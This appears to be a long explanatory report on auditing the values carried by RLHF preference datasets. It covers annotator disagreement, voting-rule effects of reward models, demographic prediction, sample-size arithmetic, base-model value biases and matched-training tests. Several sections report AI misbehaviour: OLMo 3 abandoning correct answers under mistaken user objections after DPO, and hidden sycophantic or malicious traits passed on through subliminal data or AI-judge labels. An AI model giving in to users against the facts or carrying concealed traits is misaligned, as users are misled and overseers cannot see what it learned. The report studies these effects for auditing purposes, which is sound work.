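Suppose annotators drawn at random from a large pool compare cautious answers with bolder ones over many similar pairs, and the cautious answer wins 60 per cent of the time. At least three kinds of pool could produce this result. In a wavering pool, everyone picks the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time. In a divided pool, 60 per cent of people always pick it and 40 per cent never do. In an indifferent pool, 20 per cent always pick it and the rest have no preference, so they pick it half the time.

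| Pool | Labels favouring the cautious answer | Two people agree on a pair | One person's labels on two comparable pairs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Divided | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Indifferent | 60% | 52% | 60% |

Two different people agree 52 per cent of the time in every pool, because both pick the cautious answer in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases and the bolder one in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. An auditor therefore couldn't tell the pools apart by collecting a million more anonymous labels or by asking several people about each pair. Only the last column distinguishes them, and an auditor can't fill it in without knowing which labels came from the same person.

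The difference affects what a developer can truthfully say. "Our annotators favour caution" is weakly true of everyone in the wavering pool but false of two in five people in the divided pool.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Unless the labels on a pair are unanimous, anonymous choices between two answers show the overall lean but not its source. Repeated labels from the same person solve part of the problem, because the auditor can subtract the rate at which individuals disagree with themselves from the rate at which different people disagree. The result measures lasting differences between people, and is 48 points in the divided pool, 0 in the wavering pool and 8 in the indifferent one. A "no preference" button would identify the indifferent pool directly.

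The proof assumes that a person's repeated labels are independent given their underlying preference. Someone who remembers an earlier choice and copies it would seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Using comparable pairs instead of exact repeats reduces this risk, but only if the pairs test the same quality.

An auditor therefore needs each annotator to keep the same identifier across the whole dataset. With identifiers alone, the auditor can find a group of dissenters but can't tell whether they are mostly older or mostly religious. That also requires the annotators' characteristics, recorded under the same identifiers. PRISM and Community Alignment provide these.

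### How training combines people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive, even if the dataset records it. For example, HH-RLHF's released files separate the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, but a reward model trained on the merged data has no input showing which task a label came from.

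Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They gave reward models pairs of answers to such prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. The model trained on both had to give each answer a single score, although helpfulness and harmlessness often call for opposite scores.

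They also proved that, given unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model compromises by ranking answers according to their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

In the example of the user whose widowed mother wants to move in, suppose there are three answers: practical advice, religious advice, and a mixture of the two. From best to worst, 60 per cent of annotators rank them practical, mixed, religious, and the other 40 per cent rank them mixed, religious, practical. Annotators always choose the answer they rank higher.

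| Answer | Beats practical | Beats mixed | Beats religious | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed answer gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer the practical one to it. Winning every comparison with the religious answer raises its score. If the developer had left out the religious answer, the practical one would have won by 60 to 40 with the same annotator preferences. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which answers the developer included as well as on what annotators wanted.

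Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated how often this could happen with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treated the response options as competing answers, and estimated how strongly different groups of respondents favoured each. Changing how often each option appeared, without removing any, could alter the Borda ranking for 20 per cent of the questions and the top option for 9 per cent. Most rankings were therefore robust, but survey options are much simpler than chatbot answers.

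Borda count can also reward dishonesty. In the example, the 60 per cent could make the practical answer win by pretending to prefer the religious answer to the mixed one. The mixed answer's score would then fall to 40 per cent, below the practical answer's 60. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who expect to use the finished model might, and an anonymous file would not show it.

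In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people who want different things. But pooling the labels still applies a voting rule to their preferences, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a way to look for hidden context without knowing what it is. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, and they calculate how much of the variation in scores is explained by differences between the answers. In one version of the method, this was 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. An auditor could treat a low figure as a warning that a dataset mixes different standards, but couldn't use it to determine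 whether the cause was two sets of instructions, two groups of people or inconsistency, since the method counts them all as hidden context.

### How labels lose the strength of a preference

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A by 1 unit of benefit, and 40 per cent prefer answer B by 3 units. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, 60 per cent of the labels will be for A. But A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B provides more benefit overall. If the minority preferred B by only 0.5 units, A's average advantage would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.4, but the labels would be the same.

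Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with more at stake. A company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

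How consistently a person chooses one answer over another gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who prefers A by 1 unit picks it 73 per cent of the time, and a person who prefers B by 3 units picks A only 5 per cent of the time. In the 60–40 example, A would then win 46 per cent of the labels, so the labels would correctly favour B. But A would also win 46 per cent if 45 per cent of people preferred it by 10 units and 55 per cent preferred B by 4, even though A would then be better on average. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can reliably rank answers by their average benefit without information about the annotators. Just knowing that certain pairs of labels came from the same person allows a partial correction, because it shows how much preferences vary.

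Graded labels and slider scores record how strongly people prefer an option, but each person uses the scale differently. It also isn't obvious that strength should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting strength also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a voting method that removes this incentive by recording only which option each person favours, but it discards the information that would have helped the poorer students. An auditor can leave this question open by claiming only that the labels favour A by 60 to 40, not that A serves the group best.

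### Why annotators disagree

It helps to know what people disagree about before looking for groups behind the disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two datasets whose labels had previously been public only in combined form. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different answers in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

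The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have more than one cause. The table shows the most common causes.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
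| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |

The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when classifying the same pairs (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6). Still, the percentages make it hard to believe that most disagreement comes from people missing mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not noise. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they compared different people's labels on the same pair. That comparison can't distinguish a pool of annotators who each waver from a pool divided between people with stable, opposing preferences. When one answer is much longer than the other, annotators may plausibly disagree because of length, but the same annotators might have chosen differently on another day.

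Data from PRISM fill part of this gap for length. Chen and colleagues found that people differed in how much they rewarded longer answers, and that these differences persisted across conversations. On their scale, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of participants favoured shorter answers, other things being equal. However, the researchers could not reliably identify these participants. When they estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on average across all the features measured), because the median participant had only six conversations.

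Few of the common causes of disagreement are what most people would call values. A dataset can therefore contain a lot of disagreement but little information about how groups differ on abortion or family life.

### Whether demographics predict labels

Evidence suggests that broad demographic categories such as age, gender and education only weakly predict people's labels, so an auditor may not learn much about a group's preferences from a modest sample.

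In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this on judgements of whether online comments were toxic. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans and started with a model that learned each annotator's habits separately. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built the same components for randomly shuffled groups.

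Grouping annotators by their real demographics predicted their labels no better than grouping them at random. The researchers scored predictions from 0 to 100 with a measure that weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally. For men, the model scored 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, the model already had other labels from every annotator, so the experiment shows that demographics add little once an individual's past labels are known, but not how well they predict labels on their own.

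*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later tested that directly, using five combined datasets in which 2,614 people had judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an identifier for that person. Demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and identifiers improved them much more, for people whose other labels were in the training data. Demographics made almost no difference for people who were not in the training data.

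The model probably used demographics to identify individual annotators. It improved mainly for annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset, so "Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a degree" identified one person instead of describing a group.

One of the five datasets, DICES-350, is unusually well suited to comparing groups. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes how 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The developers dropped 19 of the raters for poor-quality work. Because everyone rated the same conversations, a difference between groups can't come from one group having seen more alarming material.

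PRISM provides the test closest to a preference dataset, since its participants scored competing answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a participant would score higher. A model that made the same predictions for everyone was right 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding demographics and experience of AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the model learned patterns that didn't hold for new people. The most useful personal information was what participants had asked for in their comments on other conversations, such as shorter answers. It raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, while a better model of the average participant raised it by 1.11 points.

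Even an individual's own record may not help much. *PRISM-X* (Chen et al., 2026) returned to 530 PRISM participants two years later and reported that fine-tuning on one person's preferences brought only marginal gains over pooled data.

#### Average choices across groups

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared groups' average choices instead of predicting individuals' choices. They asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each one. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit this to an anxious team. One action in each dilemma showed more of a certain trait, such as empathy. The table gives the share of choices that favoured that action.

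| Trait | 18–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 51% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 48% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 47% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 42% | 42% | 41% |

Men and women differed by no more than 2 points on any trait, and raters from England and the United States by no more than 4. Taubenfeld and colleagues reasonably describe the results as consistent across groups.

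This is weaker evidence about any particular question, because each figure averages hundreds of dilemmas and opposite differences could cancel out. For example, if older people were more inclined to confront a boss and younger people more inclined to confront a friend, the two groups could look equally assertive. People from outside England and the United States supplied only about 7 per cent of the ratings, so the study provides little evidence about cultural differences. The raters also chose between actions rather than chatbot answers.

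#### Weak predictors can still hide a real gap

These results don't show that groups have the same preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another prefer the cautious answer. "Cautious" is the best guess for anyone in the first group, and either guess is right half the time for the second, so knowing someone's group doesn't improve accuracy. Yet the groups differ by ten percentage points, which is enough to refute a claim that the dataset matches one of them to within five.

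Group differences may also be larger when the text concerns the group itself. Both papers led by Orlikowski cite research in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did. General tests of toxicity or politeness would largely miss such an effect. To support a claim about how Irish adults want a chatbot to discuss abortion, the auditor should compare groups on pairs about abortion rather than rely on how well nationality predicts labels in general.

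### How many labels a group comparison needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between a group that favours the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time and one that favours it 50 per cent of the time. The usual standard is a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of independent labels needed from each group is then about

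n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen standard. For shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 labels per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, so distinguishing 0.55 from 0.5 takes about 1,560 labels per group.

Labels from the same person aren't independent, because people tend to agree with themselves. The auditor therefore multiplies the result by the design effect:

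design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels each person gives and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. If each person gives 50 labels and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group then needs 385 × 5.9, or about 2,270 labels, from about 45 people.

The auditor can estimate the correlation from the same figures that separated the wavering pool from the divided one:

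ρ = (same-person agreement − different-person agreement) / (1 − different-person agreement)

The correlation is 0 in the wavering pool and (1 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 1 in the divided pool. At a correlation of 0.1, people agree with themselves about 57 per cent of the time and with others 52 per cent of the time. Even this small difference has a large effect on the sample, as the table shows for people who give 50 labels each.

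| Correlation | Labels needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wavering) | 385 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2,270 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 6,040 | 121 |
| 1 (divided) | 19,250 | 385 |

In a divided pool, a person's 50th label adds no information beyond their first, so only more people will help. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is much more efficient to hire more people and have each label less. About 73 people giving 10 labels each would do as well as 45 giving 50 each, with a third of the labels. Fewer than 39 people would not be enough, however many labels each of them gave.

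By this standard, the 104 people left in DICES-350 would be enough to compare two halves of the pool, but not a dozen combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The roughly 20 crowdworkers who produced most of HH-RLHF would be too few for any such comparison, even if Anthropic had recorded who they were.

The same arithmetic applies to published gaps. The largest age difference in Taubenfeld and colleagues' results is on empathy, where people under 35 chose the empathetic action about 5 points more often than older people. If the work was spread evenly, each person gave about 14 of the empathy ratings. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on the gap is also about 5 points. The researchers compared several groups on four traits, so one gap of this size could easily be due to chance. A larger sample of younger people would show whether the gap is real.

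A large enough sample can still mislead if the groups judged different pairs. For example, if religious participants in PRISM asked about faith more often, their labels might differ from other people's because of the questions rather than what they wanted in an answer. An auditor can adjust for the subject of the prompt or, better, use pairs that both groups judged. Community Alignment's shared prompts allow this, but as few as ten people judged some of them, so the auditor would usually need to combine many prompts that test the same quality.

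## Testing which values a model takes from the data

An auditor may find that older Irish annotators disliked neutral answers about abortion, but a model trained on their labels won't necessarily avoid neutral answers. The labels may be too few to change a tendency the model already has. The model may also learn something the annotators never chose, as when GPT-2 learned from HH-RLHF to refuse safe prompts that mentioned certain ethnic groups. To find out what a model learns from the labels, an auditor has to train a model, or at least examine one.

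### How much of HH-RLHF a reward model absorbed

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both were trained on three datasets about the general quality of answers, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers had GPT-4 mark the HH-RLHF transcripts for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a transcript's score with the other features held constant.

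Before the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness lowered its scores by 0.85 points. After training, harmlessness raised them by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model had therefore learned the value Anthropic intended, at least on average.

The results on individual pairs were weaker. The first model scored the preferred reply higher in 57 per cent of pairs, and the second did so in 74 per cent. The second model had trained on the pairs it scored, so unfamiliarity can't explain its failures on the other 26 per cent.

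| Did the scores match the label? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training on HH-RLHF | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |
| Only before | 8% | 47% |

The last column must leave out the pairs on which GPT-4 had no preference, which were 73 per cent of the total. Revel and colleagues call the mismatches "alignment resistance", but many may be close calls or mistaken labels, and a model that matched every label would have memorised the mistakes too. GPT-4 and the reward model may also have learned the same idea of harmlessness from their pretraining text, and it may differ from the one Anthropic's crowdworkers held. The researchers couldn't test this without the pretraining data.

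The reward model was also sensitive to tone. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1 per cent of the pairs while keeping their meaning, the match rate fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Of the features they tracked, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. The reward model is small, with 435 million parameters, and GPT-4's scores for some features may be unreliable, so the exact figures matter less than the general result. An auditor who counts labels will include many that the model didn't follow. If those came mostly from one group of annotators, the model would have lost that group's view, but checking this requires annotator identifiers.

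### What a reward model brings with it

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, which has already learned from its pretraining text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this pretraining affects the reward model's values. They had ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

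Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while Gemma-based ones did the same for words about relationships. When one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, variations of "Love" scored highest with the Gemma version and variations of "Freedom" with the Llama version. The difference is one of degree, since even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words in their top ten.

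The researchers found the same contrast in the Llama and Gemma base models, before any reward model training. They then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. About 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of it. But reward models built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much training. Another published pair of reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but this may be because their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

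These results may not carry over to advice about a widowed mother, because they involve one-word answers to broad questions, and the models in the controlled experiment had only two or three billion parameters. Still, HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 comparisons, far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed. Two developers could train on it from different base models and end up with reward models that differ in their values, and inspecting the dataset would not reveal the difference. A claim about what a model learns from a dataset should therefore name the base model.

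### Traits that no reader would find

A model can also pick up a trait from the data that isn't visible in any record. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call an effect subliminal if data that seems to teach one thing causes large, unexpected changes in a separate area. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed that certain subsets of real records from ordinary preference datasets could give a model a particular preference, a different persona, or a habit of replying in a language that appears nowhere in the subset. The same subset worked on models with different architectures.

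In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found an unplanned effect in the training of the open model OLMo 3. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent of the time afterwards.

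Nothing in the dataset obviously teaches a model to give in when a user wrongly corrects a fact. Only 4 per cent of the records have more than one turn. A user corrects a fact in only 11 records, and the model never wrongly gives in there. An analysis of the qualities that the labels favour would have suggested the opposite effect, because when exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, the labels favoured that answer only 10.6 per cent of the time.

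The tendency to give in to objections most likely comes from the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half the dataset, one large model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains a model to write more like the large model and less like the small one, and it seems to pass on differences between them that don't show in any single pair. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half alone, the model gave in 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent when they reversed the labels.

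Deleting up to 60,000 of the most suspicious records didn't help, because the effect was spread thinly across the data. The dataset's other half, which drew its answers from 23 models, raised the rate much less. The experiments cover one behaviour in models of seven or eight billion parameters, so larger models may differ. Still, the results give an auditor a reason to check which model wrote each answer. They also show that attributing a model's behaviour to annotators can be misleading. In the half that raised the rate more, the label depended only on which model had written each answer, so nobody had compared two answers and preferred the more servile one.

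#### When only the labels carry the trait

An AI judge could in principle pass on a trait without writing any of the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write sequences of numbers and a second copy of it, instructed to love a certain animal, choose which sequences to label as preferred. They then trained the neutral model on those preferences and asked it to name its favourite animal.

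After DPO training on labels from a cat-loving judge, the model's preference for cats rose by about 5 points compared with a control. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell by about 8 points, so the labels must have carried the signal. The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas.

This experiment is only weak evidence about ordinary AI judges. The researchers worked out the labels from the judge's internal probabilities and had only preliminary results for judges that state a verdict in words, as most do. The two models were also copies of each other, which tends to strengthen such effects. The experiment provides no evidence that human annotators can transmit a trait this way. But it means that reading an AI judge's answers and labels may not be enough to rule out a hidden preference.

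### Finding hidden traits by computation

A computer may be able to find a trait that people miss when they read the records. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a search for a written instruction that would make an existing model favour the same answers as the labels do. If the best instruction is just to be helpful, the dataset probably has no strong hidden effect. An instruction to agree with users whatever they think would give the auditor something to investigate.

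Trying every possible instruction would take far too long, so their method, SALVE, works in three steps:

1. Put a block of adjustable numbers where the model's written instructions would normally go, and tune the numbers until the model fits the labels as well as possible. The model itself doesn't change.
2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions, which makes it put the numbers into words.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best fit the labels.

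Inverse Constitutional AI also turns labels into written rules, but it relies on a language model to identify patterns in the pairs, so it can fail when a trait isn't visible in them. Hu and colleagues had a language model examine number sequences generated by a model with a preference for a particular animal, then propose instructions. It named the animal in none of 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 for SALVE.

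For preference data, the researchers used two subsets of real records, one that makes models sycophantic and one that makes them malicious. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. An AI auditor then read only the recovered instruction and guessed five ways training might change a model, and another AI checked the guesses. For almost every model, at least one run produced an instruction from which the auditor could usually guess the trait. Random subsets of the same data almost always produced bland instructions and scores near zero, so false alarms were rare.

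The instructions are sometimes hard to use. One recovered from the sycophantic data began with a promise to compliment the user but ended with a warning about carbohydrates. Another specified only a friendly, playful tone, and the auditor couldn't guess the trait from it. An auditor should therefore run the method several times, with more than one model.

The larger limitation is that Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that researchers had built to have a hidden effect. One short instruction can describe only a dataset's strongest effects, and an ordinary dataset may have many weak ones. The OLMo 3 data would be a good next test. Still, the results suggest that an audit could find some effects that people cannot see by reading the data, which partly answers the worry that inspecting a dataset is pointless.

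SALVE can also find a trait that a model wouldn't learn. In the number experiments, it recovered the animal from data that barely affected two Llama models under standard training. The preference for that animal appeared when the training method changed. A recovered instruction is therefore a reason to test a trained model, but it can't replace the test.

### Whether neutral conversations carry a country's views

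Human labels might have hidden effects. For example, annotators from one country might pass on its political opinions to a model even when they judge conversations about something else.

*Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that used only PRISM's open-topic conversations. The experimenters trained four copies of a very small Qwen model with DPO, each on about 600 pairs from participants in one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). They then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

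The experimenters found no reliable sign that a model moved towards the opinions of the country whose participants had trained it. On a scale from 0 to 1, all four models matched American and British opinion at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at 0.70 to 0.72. The experimenters also calculated how much better each model matched its own country than the other three.

| Participants' country | Own-country advantage |
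|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these figures differed reliably from zero. Their pattern is also close to what four untrained copies would produce, because a model that already leans towards American and British opinion will seem to have an advantage in those two countries. It is better to compare how well different models match the same country.

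The experimenters did find slight differences in style, such as more colons from the American-trained model and more question marks from the British-trained one. But a classifier used to tell the two models' writing apart was right only about 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The experimenters warn in their post that there is plenty of room for confounders and random noise. Because the model was small and the pairs were few, the null result doesn't rule out an effect in a larger dataset.

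An auditor can't assume that data from a country will make a model more like the people who live there, even when the model is trained for that purpose. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored how well models reproduced the answers of surveyed populations before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture. Across 1,440 comparisons by demographic group, German fine-tuning improved the score in 42.5 per cent and lowered it in 49.7 per cent. The results for Mexican fine-tuning were about as poor. Within Germany, German fine-tuning improved the score in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

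### A matched-training test

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a group's labels is to train models that differ only in whose labels they learn from. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers, mostly to prompts about gender, for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

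| Groups compared | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women and men | Women's ratings gave 3.5 points less toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Liberals' ratings gave 4.9 points more emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | White participants' ratings gave 4.6 points more emotional awareness |

These effects were small and appeared only in the quality being rated. For instance, models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

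Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than the other groups did, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps the other groups' stricter ratings gave their models more to correct. An auditor who assumed that high ratings from a group produce high scores in a model would have predicted the wrong result.

Ali and colleagues did not establish how much chance affected their results. Each participant rated only five of 1,761 answers, so contrasting groups must often have judged different answers. All seven models learned from the same samples of people, so an accidental difference between two samples could appear in every model. Training on randomly chosen groups would have shown how large such differences usually are.

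*Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* points out that fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift a model's answers to open-ended questions, so the audit needs a further control. Shuffled labels can show how much of a change comes from this effect. The auditor keeps the same pairs but decides each label with a coin toss, so the model trains on the same text without learning anyone's preference.

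A full test could go as follows:

1. Before training, write several hundred value questions that don't appear in the dataset. Include some on unrelated subjects, to catch effects nobody expected.
2. Choose a base model and keep all training settings the same.
3. Train one version on the full dataset, one on the group's labels, and one on shuffled labels. Also train versions on randomly chosen annotators, using the same pairs and the same number of labels as for the group.
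4. Repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data can differ.
5. Repeat the whole test with a second base model.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what annotators aged 55 and over would teach a model about abortion. Each held-out question has a neutral answer and one that takes a side. The results below are invented.

| Training | Neutral answers chosen |
|---|---|
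| None | 62% |
| Shuffled labels | 64% |
| Full dataset | 71% |
| Random annotators, 20 draws | 67–73% |
| Annotators aged 55 and over | 58% |

Training on the pairs without any consistent preference moved the model by 2 points, and training on the full set of labels moved it by another 7. The version trained on older annotators' labels chose fewer neutral answers than any of the 20 random versions, which would happen about once in 21 tries if age made no difference. If a survey found that older Irish adults chose the neutral answer 45 per cent of the time, the model would have moved towards that figure but would still be 13 points away.

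This comparison detects both hidden and visible effects of the labels, because the auditor doesn't need to know which records caused a change. But it can detect only changes that the questions cover. A questionnaire about abortion would have missed OLMo 3's tendency to give in to objections. Running SALVE first could suggest other questions to ask. If the developer uses RLHF, the auditor should train reward models in the same way and compare their scores on the held-out answers.

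### What later training could change

A matched-training test measures what a dataset does to a particular base model, but developers usually shape a model in other ways too. They may add other preference datasets, train on tasks with checkable answers, or give the finished model written instructions. Any of these could weaken or strengthen a tendency the test finds.

After DPO, OLMo 3's developers trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and it still gave in to objections about as often as before this extra training. This evidence covers only one behaviour in one model, so other tendencies may well be less durable.

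Blank and colleagues could trace the change to DPO because OLMo's developers had released a copy of the model from each training stage. An auditor with such copies can ask them all the same held-out questions and see when a tendency appears. An auditor with only the finished model can't tell whether a preference for neutral answers came from pretraining, the audited dataset, or something the developer did afterwards.

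## Writing documentation that others can check

Auditors often can't run a test because nobody recorded a simple fact, such as when an annotator gave a label or which model wrote an answer. Dataset documentation is supposed to prevent this, and researchers have proposed standard formats for it since 2018. Most of these formats require developers to describe what they did, but an auditor also needs evidence that could show the description is wrong.

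### What the standard formats ask

Bender and Friedman proposed Data Statements in 2018 to help readers of language research judge whose speech and judgments a dataset contains. Gebru and colleagues proposed Datasheets for Datasets the same year, modelled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. In 2022, Google researchers introduced Data Cards, which summarise a dataset for readers with different levels of expertise. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions specifically for crowdsourced labels. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a metadata format that software can read. An extension to Croissant covers annotation.

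| Format | Annotators | Instructions | How individual labels became final ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Statements | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class and training, for annotators and for the people who wrote their guidelines | No separate question | No separate question |
| Datasheets for Datasets | Who did the work and what they earned | How the developer labelled the data | Whether the developer kept the raw data |
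| CrowdWorkSheets | How the developer selected them, their demographics as a group, their pay and the platform | The exact text, and how the developer tested its wording | How individual answers relate to the released labels, and who disagreed |
| Data Cards | Their number, expertise and background | A summary of the task and instructions | How the developer settled disagreements |
| Croissant, with its extension | Demographics and platform | A description of the annotation process | Labels per item, and an analysis of disagreement |

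CrowdWorkSheets comes closest to what an auditor of values needs. One of its questions is whether some perspectives would be harmful to include and, if so, how the developer screened them out. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an imaginary dataset of toxic tweets whose developer wants to exclude people who take part in hateful online communities. The developer therefore rejects anyone who fails to mark several obviously toxic tweets as toxic. A reader of the completed form would learn that the developer had selected annotators partly for their views, but not how many people the test excluded or how they would have labelled the rest of the data.

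Croissant lets a developer list each file with its version and hash, so a program can check whether a downloaded copy matches. But its fields about annotators accept free text, so "diverse crowdworkers" would be a valid entry. None of the five formats requires a developer to release individual labels.

### From a description to evidence

Suppose a developer writes that 500 adults in Ireland labelled its data, that it asked them for their own opinions, and that it removed low-quality work. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

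| Description | Evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|
| 500 people took part | A pseudonymous identifier on every label, so that anyone can count the people and their shares of the work |
| They lived in Ireland | Recruitment and payment records, which an independent auditor compares with a random sample of annotators |
| The developer asked for their own opinions | The full instructions and a copy of the screen, with the dates on which each version was in use |
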